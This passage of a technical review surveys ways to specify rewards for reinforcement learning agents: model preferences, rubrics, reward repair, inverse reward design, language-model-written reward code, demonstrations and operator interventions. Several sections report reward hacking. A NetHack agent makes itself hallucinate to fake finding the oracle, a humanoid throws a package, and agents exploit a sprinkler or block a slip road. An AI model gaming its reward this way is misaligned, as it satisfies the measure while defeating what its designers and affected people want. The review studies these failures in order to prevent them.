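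The team compared the method with reward machines and other hand-written rewards, measuring reward per step of practice. On two of four grid tasks, the dynamic version of the method became the most efficient after enough training. On the other two, both versions were competitive and often better than the alternatives. The method also worked when positions in the grids were continuous. Both versions beat every alternative on two further tasks, one of which involved a warehouse robot whose state consists of 12 numbers.

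It is hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from using preferences. None of the hand-written rewards included the distance to the next subgoal, which helps guide the agent between subgoals. The description of the reward machine is also inconsistent. In the main text it gives +1 for each correct change of stage, but in an appendix it gives +5, with further penalties and a final bonus of 10.

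Whoever writes the automaton has to know the subgoals, the orders in which the agent may complete them and how to detect each one. They also need a sensible measure of distance. If a wall blocks the way, straight-line distance can rank an agent stuck behind the wall above one that is walking around it. Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge that simple distances may not be enough in complex settings and that automata for large tasks are difficult to construct. For example, if an agent can collect ten items in any order, the automaton needs $2^{10}$ = 1,024 stages just to record which ones the agent has.

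### Measuring progress against demonstrations

A recording of someone doing the task well can replace the list of subgoals. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, treat every frame of a demonstration as a subgoal. They start with a robot policy that has learned by imitation and succeeds about 40% of the time, and they let it make 500 more attempts at the task. The program then compares segments of these attempts and of the demonstrations:

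1. A pretrained network converts each camera image into a list of numbers. The closer the robot's image at time $t$ is to frame $j$ of the demonstration, the higher the probability $P_{t,j}$ that the robot has reached that frame.
2. The program calculates how well the robot has covered all the frames up to $j$ in order by time $t$. This coverage, written $C_{t,j}$, is the larger of two numbers. One is the coverage of the same frames a step earlier, so the robot keeps any credit it has already earned. The other is the current coverage of the frames before $j$, multiplied by $P_{t,j}$, which extends the credit by one frame.
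3. If the demonstration has $n$ frames, the robot's progress at time $t$ is $C_{t,n-1}P_{t,n}$.
4. The score of a segment is the progress at its end minus the progress just before it began. With several demonstrations, the program uses whichever gives the highest score.
5. The program prefers the segment with the higher score and discards the pair if the scores are too close.
6. A version of contrastive preference learning trains the policy directly on these preferences, without a learned reward.

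Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Suppose progress rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in one segment and stays at 0.9 in another while the robot does nothing. Adding up the progress at every step would give the idle segment the higher score. The table shows the success rates for both ways of scoring.

| Task | Adding up progress | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 32% | 97% |
| Moving a can | 71% | 89% |
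| Placing a nut on a rod | 42% | 72% |
| Passing a hammer between two arms | 47% | 59% |
| Assembling a frame and hanging a tool | 41% | 56% |

The policy succeeded at the cube task 44% of the time before this training, so adding up progress made it worse. Preference functions can evidently contain the same kind of mistake as hand-written rewards.

With the correct score, the automatic preferences worked about as well as preferences calculated from the benchmark's detailed rewards on the first three tasks, except in one case with a second type of policy. They worked better on the last two tasks, where the benchmark rewards only success.

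Luu and colleagues also applied the method to a large pretrained robot model, with only 5 demonstrations and 20 attempts for each of ten household tasks. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Imitating the demonstrations and the successful attempts reached 64.8%, and required the simulator to report which attempts had succeeded. Neither method learned to put two moka pots on a stove, a task on which all 20 attempts had failed.

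The designer has to provide the demonstrations, although 10 to 20 were enough to produce good preferences in the two tasks where the team varied the number. The designer also has to choose how close two scores can be before the program discards the pair. A very strict threshold made the remaining preferences almost perfectly accurate but left too few of them, and the policy got worse.

The choice of image network mattered even more. In the nut task, switching to either of two other pretrained networks reduced success from 72% to 53% or 43%, compared with 39% before training. The method also assumes that progress mostly goes in one direction. A robot with a poor grip on a tool may be right to put it down and pick it up again, but a segment that shows only the putting down will get a low score.

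### Describing the task in a phrase

The designer has to specify far less for a vision-language model, because the model has already learned from its training data what a drawer is and what an open one looks like. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used such models to compare camera images of simulated tasks. They first prompted the model to describe two images and any difference between them in terms of achieving the goal. In a second prompt, they told it to choose the image that better achieved the goal or answer that it was unsure. They discarded the unsure answers and fitted a reward network to the rest, as they would have with human answers. They changed only the description of the goal from task to task, and for one task it was just "to open the drawer".

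The model never has to evaluate an action. In the robot-arm tasks, for example, the policy controls the gripper with four continuous numbers, but the model receives only the resulting images.

On six of the seven tasks, policies trained this way did at least as well as policies trained on comparisons from the true reward, and they did worse on the seventh, folding a cloth. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the benchmark's reward includes an unnecessary bonus for grasping the cube. Asking the same model to score single images from 0 to 1 gave worse results on every task. In the drawer task, the learned reward was 0 everywhere, probably because the model scored most images 0.

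In every task, the model gave more correct answers than incorrect ones, and it was generally more accurate when the images showed clearly different amounts of progress. In six tasks, the maximum number of labels ranged from 10,000 to 20,000. A person working at the 2017 pace would need 17 to 28 hours to give 20,000 answers. But a usage quota limited the cloth task to 500 model labels.

Wang and colleagues specified more than the goal description. They also moved the camera so that the object was near the centre of the image, started the gripper close to it and used a different model for the cloth task. In the robot-arm tasks, they made the robot invisible to focus the model's comparisons on the object. This probably improved the labels, but it also prevents the learned reward from penalizing an arm for scraping along the table. And since the model compares single images, its labels can't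 take into account how fast anything is moving.

The descriptions also contain decisions. The sweeping task's description, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", is almost a formula. In another task, the robot has to move a glass of water as close as possible to a target "without causing too many water droplets to spill". The designers didn't specify how many droplets are too many, so the model's answers determined how to trade spilled water against distance. This is the same kind of trade-off as tumour size against toxicity in the cancer task. The designers can write the prompt without deciding on a trade-off, but the trained robot still acts on whichever one the model's answers imply.

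### Better labels, cheaper labels and harmless errors

Several later methods change what the model compares. *CoRe* (2026) uses videos, which can show how something moves, and leaves out pairs that the model labels incomparable. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, 2026) uses rankings of more than two images. Its response model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best image, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Policies trained on these rankings did about as well as policies trained on pairs, including those from RL-VLM-F. Other methods change what the program learns from the answers. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), for example, trains the policy directly on them.

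Calling a large model thousands of times is expensive. A cheaper option is to have a smaller network score how well each image matches a written description, and to prefer the image with the higher score. But *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* warns that such scores are often noisy and depend heavily on the description's wording. When Luu and colleagues replaced their own progress scores with this kind of score, success in the cube task fell from 97% to 36%. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) therefore starts with the cheaper labels and asks a more reliable judge about selected pairs.

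Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a small model and make its mistakes less harmful. Their agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the task. The program fits a score $r(s)$ to the model's preferences between images, squeezes it into the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses the result as the potential $\Phi(s)$ in potential shaping:

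$$\Phi(s) = \frac{0.9}{1+e^{-r(s)}}$$

Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, so wrong labels can slow learning but can't make a different behaviour optimal. In the tests on simulated robot arms, learning was faster even though the small model's labels were less accurate.

This protection depends on a reliable test of success. A single measurement can test whether a robot has opened a drawer, but to test whether it has folded a shirt neatly, someone would first have to define "neatly". Avoiding that definition may be the reason for using preferences.

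### Sensitivity to wording

The clearest evidence about wording comes from NetHack, a computer game about exploring a dungeon. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) had a language model compare pairs of short messages that appear during the game, such as "The door opens." The model labelled 500,000 pairs, which would take a person 417 to 694 hours at the 2017 pace. *Motif* then fitted a reward to these labels, and an agent trained only on that reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself.

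The designers could also change the agent's behaviour by adding a short instruction to the prompt. Compared with a prompt that gave no information about the game, an instruction to prefer collecting gold led the agent to collect 106% more gold, and one to prefer combat led it to make 150% more kills. But the combat instruction also produced a reward that encouraged attacking the player's own pet, which was among the least rewarded behaviours under the usual prompt. The instruction didn't mention pets, and a designer might not have thought of them.

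In a harder task, the agent earned a reward for finding a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon, on top of the reward learned from the model's preferences. With the usual prompt, the agent hardly ever left the first level. It waited for a particular monster, killed it and ate the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. Other monsters then sometimes looked like the oracle, and the game counted finding one of them as success. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to go down and look for the real oracle.

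The faulty success test was part of the game, so the language model was not the only cause. But an agent trained on the game's reward alone didn't discover the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to bad behaviour together. The experiment still shows that a seemingly harmless change of wording can determine whether the agent exploits a flaw. This effect is hard to predict, since the same rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximize the game score.

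The model also tended to prefer longer messages, whatever they were about. Collecting more labels doesn't correct a bias like this, because the new labels contain it too, and with half a million labels the program can learn it very accurately.

Here too, the designers wrote more than the prompt. They set the lower half of the learned rewards to zero to reduce noise. They also divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode, so its second appearance gave only an eighth of the reward. Without such a rule, an agent might open and close the same door forever to collect the reward.

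Despite these problems, preferences seem to be a better way to get a reward from a language model than the alternatives. Müller and Kudenko summarize a 2025 study by Klissarov and others that compared preferences, direct scores, similarity to a description and rewards that the model writes as code. Learning from preferences was the most effective, although the rewards were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. The language models also reasoned unreliably about how an environment would respond to actions, which is a good reason to ask them about outcomes rather than which action to take.

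### Principles and rubrics

Chatbot developers use longer texts to tell a model how to judge. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles in ordinary language, and a language model picks the response that fits them better. Wang and colleagues describe the method as mixing preference labels from a language model with labels from people. The principles serve the same purpose as the written instructions for the contractors in 2017.

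A rubric is more specific. It lists criteria for a good response, often with points for each. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the total can serve as the reward or determine which of two responses is better. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising them to call an ambulance, 2 for plain language and 2 for asking about their medicines. A response that meets only the first criterion beats one that meets only the other two, by 5 to 4. If the ambulance advice were worth 3 points, the order would be reversed. These points are hand-written rewards, and they raise the same difficulty as the −60 for a death in the cancer task. The designer can leave out the points and have the model weigh the criteria, but then the trade-off depends on the model.

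The main advantage of principles and rubrics is that people can read them. A doctor who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can point out that 3 points for calling an ambulance is too few, and the developers can correct it before training starts. Nobody could find the same mistake by looking at the weights of a reward network. But reading a rubric doesn't show how the grading model will apply it. If a criterion requires a complete answer and the grading model tends to favour long ones, the chatbot may learn to pad its answers even though the rubric is sensible.

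A fixed list of criteria can also leave out something that matters to the judge. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) keeps a human judge, who can explain each choice in writing. A language model then matches the explanation to a list of features that the designers chose in advance, and the program adjusts the reward for the relevant moments in the clip. For a robot moving among people, the list was distance to the goal, distance to humans and speed. In one example, the judge explained that the preferred robot had been slower and "less close to hitting a human/wall". The model correctly picked out speed and distance to humans, but walls weren't on the list, so that part of the explanation was lost.

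### Checking the model's judgement

A short prompt can work because the model fills in what the designer leaves out. For an ordinary task such as opening a drawer, this saves a lot of work, since most people would agree with what the model fills in. Relying on the model this way is riskier when people disagree about the right trade-off or when the training data contain little about the task. The designer has to look for the model's assumptions in its answers, because the prompt doesn't state them.

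A person can check the model's preferences by judging a random sample of the same pairs. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 400 comparisons take 20 to 33 minutes. If the person and the model agree on 80% of them, the true rate of agreement is probably within about 4 percentage points of that. Researchers can also test the model without more human judgments by swapping the order of the two images or rewording the prompt, since neither should change its answers.

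But the rate of agreement doesn't show whether the mistakes have a pattern. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but if the model always prefers images in which the gripper hides the cube, the agent can learn to hide the cube. A sample from early in training may contain few such images, so it makes sense to check again after the agent has had time to learn what the model rewards. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest examining the trained policy's behaviour before using it where safety matters, because the model's biases may pass through the reward to the policy.

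## Starting from a rough reward, demonstrations or corrections

People usually know more about a task than they can express by choosing between two clips. Someone who can't write a good reward can often write a rough one, steer a robot through the task a few times, or take over when it goes wrong. Each can replace many comparisons, but the program needs a sensible way to interpret that input.

### Repairing a written reward

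A rough reward may be right about most behaviour and badly wrong about a little of it. Learning a new reward from scratch then wastes comparisons on the parts that were already right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and use comparisons only to correct it. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), trains the agent on

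$$\hat R(s,a,s') = R_0(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where $R_0$ is the written reward, $s'$ is the next state and $g$ is a correction that starts at zero. A neural network represents the correction. The designer also supplies a reference policy, such as a few simple rules or the policy already in use. Each round has three steps:

1. The program trains a policy on the corrected reward.
2. It records trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy, and the judge compares every trajectory of one kind with every trajectory of the other.
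3. The program fits the correction again, using all the answers so far.

An agent trained on a flawed reward tends to find the flaws, so its trajectories show where the reward needs correcting. Comparing them with trajectories from the reference policy helps expose a flaw, because two trajectories from the flawed policy would often share it, and a preference between them would reveal little about it.

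Suppose the written reward gives one trajectory 10 and another 6, but the judge prefers the one with 6. The program could fit this answer by raising the 6 or by lowering the 10. PBRR favours lowering the 10, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too generous to some behaviour. It chooses the correction that minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{win}})^2\big]$$

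where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a trajectory. $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry term, which is large when the corrected reward makes the judge's answers improbable. The middle term discourages changes to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. In pairs that it ranks wrongly, the last term discourages changes to the winner, so the program mostly lowers the loser. Both weights are 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so they shrink as answers accumulate.

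Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct an example in which this works very well. An agent chooses once among, say, 100 actions. The written reward ranks a bad action first and the best action second, while the reference policy always takes a decent action that the written reward ranks lower. The judge prefers the decent action to the bad one, so PBRR moves the bad action below the decent one. The best action then ranks first after a single comparison. Pairs chosen at random would include the bad action once in 50 comparisons on average.

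They also show how the method can get stuck. Suppose the agent's new action is better than the reference but isn't the best available. If the written reward already ranks those two correctly, the judge's answer changes nothing, and the agent never tries the best one.

A variant of PBRR avoids this by sometimes comparing other, more informative pairs of policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this variant's total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for an earlier method that learns from scratch. The proof assumes that the return is a weighted sum of known features. Finding the most informative pair is intractable for neural network rewards, so the experiments used the version without this step. Given unlimited, error-free answers from a judge who compares trajectories by regret, that version is guaranteed to produce a final policy at least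 as good as the reference policy, which is a weak guarantee if the reference policy is poor.

### How repair compares with learning from scratch

The tests used four simulated tasks in which the written reward is known to produce bad behaviour. A scripted teacher chose between pairs of behaviours based on their total true reward, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model.

| Task | What the written reward gets wrong | What an agent trained on it does | Comparisons per round |
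|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Saves money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
| Steering self-driving cars onto a motorway | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Blocks the slip road so that motorway traffic stays fast | 361 |
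| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Gives reward at a sprinkler that makes dry plants look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR beat every alternative on three of the tasks, and on the traffic task it matched a method that learned the whole reward from scratch. By the end of training, it matched or beat all the alternatives on all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. These results are averages over only three runs.

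Learning from scratch was also unstable. In the tomato task, after 1,800 comparisons, that method had learned to reward the agent for being at a tomato plant, so the agent went to one plant and stayed there. The true reward counts only the first visit to each plant, when the agent waters it. The learned reward still fit the teacher's answers, since the teacher had always preferred trajectories that visited more plants.

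The designer doesn't need a good reference policy, because PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised one. But performance fell on all four tasks when the team replaced PBRR's fitting rule with the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. That fit raises the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent then copies that behaviour.

The repaired rewards also worked fairly well for training new agents, the test that had exposed the fragile rewards in HalfCheetah. The new agents came close to the best possible performance on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, but performance on the insulin task got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair.

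None of these answers came from people. At the 2017 pace, a person would need 5 to 9 hours to make 6,241 comparisons, and longer for whole trajectories, which take more time to watch than short clips. That count overstates the effort needed, because the pairs contain only 158 different trajectories. A judge with consistent preferences could settle every pair by ranking all 158, which would take about 1,000 comparisons, still a lot of work for one round.

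### When the rough reward already helps

If a written reward already leads the agent towards the goal, a simpler correction works. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction, but uses the ordinary fit and compares segments of the agent's own behaviour, without a reference policy. For simulated robot arms, the rough reward was just the negative sum of the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its target.

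The rough reward greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. With 500 scripted answers instead of the usual 5,000, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the same algorithm with a rough reward stayed at 85% or more. The rough reward also helped when the teacher made mistakes. On a button-pressing task where the teacher answered 10% of queries wrongly, the success rate was 99% with the rough reward and 16% without it. With 15% wrong answers, it was 46% with the rough reward and 2% without it. Agents trained on rough rewards alone, without a correction, never got above 60% in the team's tests.

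The team also asked five volunteers for 400 comparisons on a window-opening task, which would take 20 to 33 minutes at the 2017 pace. The agent with a rough reward learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. However, the screen showed volunteers each clip's total reward as a guide, and a designer with a new task would not have that number.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this simpler method on their four tasks, and it did poorly on the tomato task. The agent went straight to the sprinkler, so the comparisons covered only the few plants on the way. The correction raised the reward for those plants, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. The researchers suspect that the method works on robot arms because the rough rewards there already produce real progress. A designer can check whether a rough reward does this before asking anyone for comparisons, by training one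 agent on it and watching what the agent does.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A written reward can also be useful without any comparisons. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat such a reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose someone writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, and the robot later encounters lava. The reward has no penalty for lava only because the designer never thought of it.

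The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in their own test environment. If the true reward has weights $w$, the probability that the designer writes the weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the robot's behaviour in the test environment when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ is a measure of how good the designer is at writing rewards. The program uses this formula in reverse to find out which true weights are plausible. The test environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the true weight for lava has no effect on the formula. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot should treat its value as unknown.

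The robot then plans for the worst plausible case. Suppose the direct route crosses one square of lava, a detour adds four steps that each lower the reward by 1, and the reward for crossing the lava could be anything from −10 to 10. A robot that took the written reward literally would choose the direct route. In the worst case, the direct route loses 10 and the detour loses only 4, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

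In small simulated worlds, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. It avoided lava even when it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

One drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect it will need to ask the designer further questions. Their method also has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, and it assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the available features. The zero point is a problem again, because adding a constant to a feature can change which plan has the best worst case, so the designer has to choose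 a baseline.

Inverse reward design and PBRR address different mistakes in the written reward. Inverse reward design assumes the reward works well where the designer tested it, and protects the robot in new places. PBRR can start from a reward that fails in the original environment, but needs comparisons to show how it fails. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a follow-up to inverse reward design, lets designers write a separate reward for each test environment and combines them into one. This took designers less work and led to better results than writing a single reward for all the environments.

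### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now write the rough reward. Eureka, introduced in 2023, gives a model (GPT-4 in the original version) the task description and the simulator's code and asks for several reward functions. It trains an agent on each, picks the best, and has the model improve that one using statistics on how each term of the reward changed during training. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched human experts at designing rewards in 83% of 29 environments. *MLREF* (2026) describes the usual search as five rounds of 16 candidates, so each task takes 80 training runs.

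The person supplies the description and a way to measure success, and can also take part in the search. Text2Reward revises its code in response to human feedback, and *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that the method matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of 17 tasks. In-context preference learning, a later variant of Eureka's approach, asks people to rank videos of the trained agents and shows the rankings to the language model before it writes the next rewards. Each ranking helps to choose between whole reward functions, but every agent ranked requires its own training run.

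Eureka's weakness is that its statistics don't show how the agent succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a simulated humanoid that walks up to a package and gently pushes it to a target. Eureka's reward produced one that threw the package, which counted as a success because the package reached the target.

Their own system has GPT-5 divide the instruction into subtasks, write a reward term for each, review videos of the trained agents and revise the code to fix what went wrong. On 12 tabletop tasks, both it and Eureka did much better than the hand-written rewards, but only the new system learned to plug in a charger. On four humanoid tasks, the new system succeeded about as often as Eureka and followed the instructions more closely. Another language model scored how closely the agents followed the instructions, so the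 improvement may partly reflect what such models detect in a video.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) included human judges. Its system also reviews videos and keeps a record of every reward it has tried, so it can return to an earlier one when a change makes things worse. The judges preferred its results to those of other systems in 51–63% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

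The same study allows a rough comparison between writing reward code and learning a reward from a language model's preferences. For the second approach, it adapted a method called LAPP. The scores measure how fully the robot performed the requested movement.

| Movement | Reward code (*ROOT*) | Learned from a model's preferences (LAPP) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, trot | 87% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, pace | 78% | 7% |
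| Four-legged robot, canter | 71% | 71% |
| Ant robot, spider-like creep | 36% | 54% |

A trot can be defined simply by which feet touch the ground together, and a model can write that down. "Spider-like" is much harder to define, which may be why preferences did better there. But this pattern comes from very few tasks, and Sadikoglu and colleagues had removed the hand-written reward that LAPP normally uses alongside preferences.

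Reward code takes little human time but a lot of training. For each tabletop task, Lee and colleagues ran five rounds of four candidates and trained each candidate for 50 million steps, or a billion steps in total. A real robot taking 50 steps a second would need about 230 days to do the same. The code also uses quantities such as the exact position of the package, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

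Newer agents also do more of the specification. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra built the environment and the program that evaluates success, then ran a small version of Eureka's search, with two rounds of two candidates. This saves more work, but a person has to check the evaluator as well as the reward.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration can carry much more information than a comparison. If someone picks one of 1,000 equally available ways to move a cup, the choice provides about 10 bits, against at most one bit for an answer about two clips. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such choices to infer a reward. A common version assumes that the person performs trajectory $\tau$ with probability

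$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\big(R(\tau)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a choice among all possible trajectories instead of two. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best-fitting weights make the agent's average features match those of the demonstrations. For example, if the demonstrator keeps the cup 30 cm from people's faces on average and the agent keeps it 12 cm away, the program raises the weight on that distance and trains the agent again.

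The formula assumes that the person could have performed any of the trajectories. Nobody can make a simulated hopper do a backflip by controlling its joints manually, and a program that treated the failed attempts as what the person wanted would learn to reward falling over. Even when people can do the task, awkward controls may make them steer jerkily, and the program can't distinguish that from a preference for jerky movement.

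Like other learned rewards, a reward inferred from demonstrations is usually a neural network that people can't read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for reward code that explains the demonstrations, so that a designer can inspect the reward.

Demonstrations and comparisons can work together. On the button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues reached 100% success by learning a reward network from demonstrations, keeping it fixed, and learning a separate correction from comparisons. When they instead continued training the demonstration network itself on comparisons, success stopped rising at 20%. They attribute this partly to the sudden change in what the network is trained to do.

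That reward came from 50 demonstrations, but on most tasks a formula based on distances was a better starting point. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the demonstration reward led to 46% success on the button task, compared with 99% for the formula. The team attributes this to the narrow range of situations the demonstrations covered. Demonstrations worked best when the agent had only camera images, which don't directly give the object's position.

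### Interventions as preferences

An operator can also watch a real robot practise and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over reveals an action preference, because the operator's action in that state was better than the one the robot was about to take. The operator doesn't have to judge joint torques. In the experiments below, operators steered the gripper with a 3D mouse, and the program recorded both actions as numbers.

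An earlier system, HIL-SERL, adds the operator's actions to the robot's experience and trains on a reward of 1 for success. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, noticed a problem with this. If the operator rescues a bad attempt and it succeeds, the robot's mistakes before the rescue also get credit. Their method, PACT, corrects the credit as follows:

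1. The operator gives 20 demonstrations, and a small network learns to estimate from them how much of the task is complete.
2. After each rescue, the program looks back for a stretch in which the estimated progress fell.
3. It calculates $A = \max\big(Q(s,a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{human}}),\, 0\big)$, where $Q$ is the estimated long-run value and $s$ is the state in which the operator took over. This is positive only if the program overrates the rejected action.
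4. It subtracts up to $A$ from the estimated values in the bad stretch, with about 5% of $A$ at the start and all of it at the end.
5. It moves the policy's average action towards the operator's and away from the rejected one.

Unlike direct preference optimisation, step 5 uses the distance between actions instead of their probabilities. A policy's actions usually vary less as it improves, and the difference in log-probability between two actions is inversely proportional to the square of that spread. If the spread shrinks to a tenth, the same two actions differ 100 times as much in log-probability, which makes training on probabilities unstable.

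Across five tasks with a real robot arm, such as pressing down a toaster's handle and moving a part between pegs, PACT's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. The peg task improved most, from 10% to 62.5%. Average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47% to 32%. Multiplying training time by this share for each task suggests that the operator steered for an average of about 24 minutes per task instead of 40, though someone had to watch the whole time.

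PACT's corrected values are not especially accurate. In the bad stretches, HIL-SERL slightly overestimated values while PACT underestimated them, and PACT's average error was larger on four of the five tasks. Liu and colleagues describe the correction as a push in the right direction rather than a precise value. They also warn that the progress estimate may fail on tasks that involve repeated movements or require steps backwards.

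Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use interventions to adjust the policy but let the program decide how much each one should count. A gate, a network with an output between 0 and 1, sets this weight for every state. In states where the operator intervened, its target is

$$\beta(s) = \sigma\big(Q(s,a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})\big)$$

where $a_{\text{policy}}$ is what the current policy would do. An old intervention therefore counts for less once the robot has learned something as good. Elsewhere the target is 0.

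The table shows how often each method succeeded without human help after training on a Franka arm. SILRI partly imitates the operator, and HACO learns from interventions without any reward for success.

| Task | HIL-SERL | SILRI | HACO | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 98% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 36% | 46% | 6% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 4% | 68% |

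HACO's results suggest that interventions can't replace a test of success. When Mo and colleagues removed the success reward's influence on their own policy, it pressed the bell in only 34% of attempts. The designer therefore still has to specify success, in this case with a classifier that recognises it from camera images. The interventions shaped how the arm did the task. Without the preference signal, the arm tended to move sideways near the bell, which could tip the bell over, instead of pressing from above.

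The team also tested less helpful interventions, in which the operator moved the arm away from danger but not towards the goal. Success with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% for SILRI. OHP-RL is therefore a better choice when operators can recognise danger but don't know the best next move. It needed fewer interventions as training went on, but the paper reports intervention rates, not hours of human work. Long tasks and tasks with ambiguous success remained difficult.

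### Choosing a method for handing over a cup

Suppose a designer wants a robot arm to hand a cup of water to a seated person. The designer has a simulator, and someone can steer the arm with a 3D mouse. The table estimates the human time for three approaches. The numbers of comparisons and demonstrations are also assumptions, since none of the experiments above measured how many this task needs.

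| | 700 comparisons | 20 demonstrations | Rough reward and 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the reward | None | None | 60 min (assumed) |
| Other preparation | 30 min to write instructions (assumed) | 30 min to learn the controls (assumed) | 30 min to write instructions (assumed) |
| Time per item | 10 s (assumed) | 90 s, including resetting the cup (assumed) | 10 s (assumed) |
| Time for all items | 117 min | 30 min | 17 min |
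| Total | 147 min | 60 min | 107 min |

The assumed 10 seconds per answer is longer than the 3 to 5 seconds people took in 2017, because a handover doesn't fit into a 1.5-second clip. If each answer took less than 6 seconds, making 700 comparisons would take less time than writing the reward and making 100.

Twenty demonstrations are unlikely to be enough, although demonstrations look like the least work. Plain imitation failed in most of the real-arm runs by Torne and colleagues, even though it usually had at least 100 demonstrations. PACT also started with 20 demonstrations, but then needed an operator during training. If the cup task took PACT's average of 63 minutes (another assumption), the total would be about two hours. Someone, or at least a dummy hand, would also have to receive the cup every time.

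With a simulator, the rough reward seems the best place to start. The designer can penalize tilting the cup and the distance between the cup and the person's hand. An agent trained on this will probably thrust the cup at the person, since nothing in the reward discourages speed. The designer can program a slow handover along a fixed path as the reference policy. The 100 comparisons are enough for four rounds of PBRR, each with five recordings from the agent and five from the reference policy. If the judge prefers the slow handovers, the correction should lower the reward for moving fast near the person and leave the rest mostly unchanged. The network's inputs have to include the cup's speed and its distance from the person's face.

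A hundred answers may be too few. The smallest tests of PBRR used 361 per round, and the volunteers in the window-opening task gave 400. With 400 answers, starting from a rough reward would take 157 minutes, slightly more than the estimate for 700 comparisons alone. But without a rough reward, 700 comparisons may be far too few, since simulated arms often needed thousands.

Without a simulator, the designer should start with demonstrations and interventions instead, because the arm would have to practise in the real world. An untrained arm shouldn't be moving a cup of water near anyone's face.
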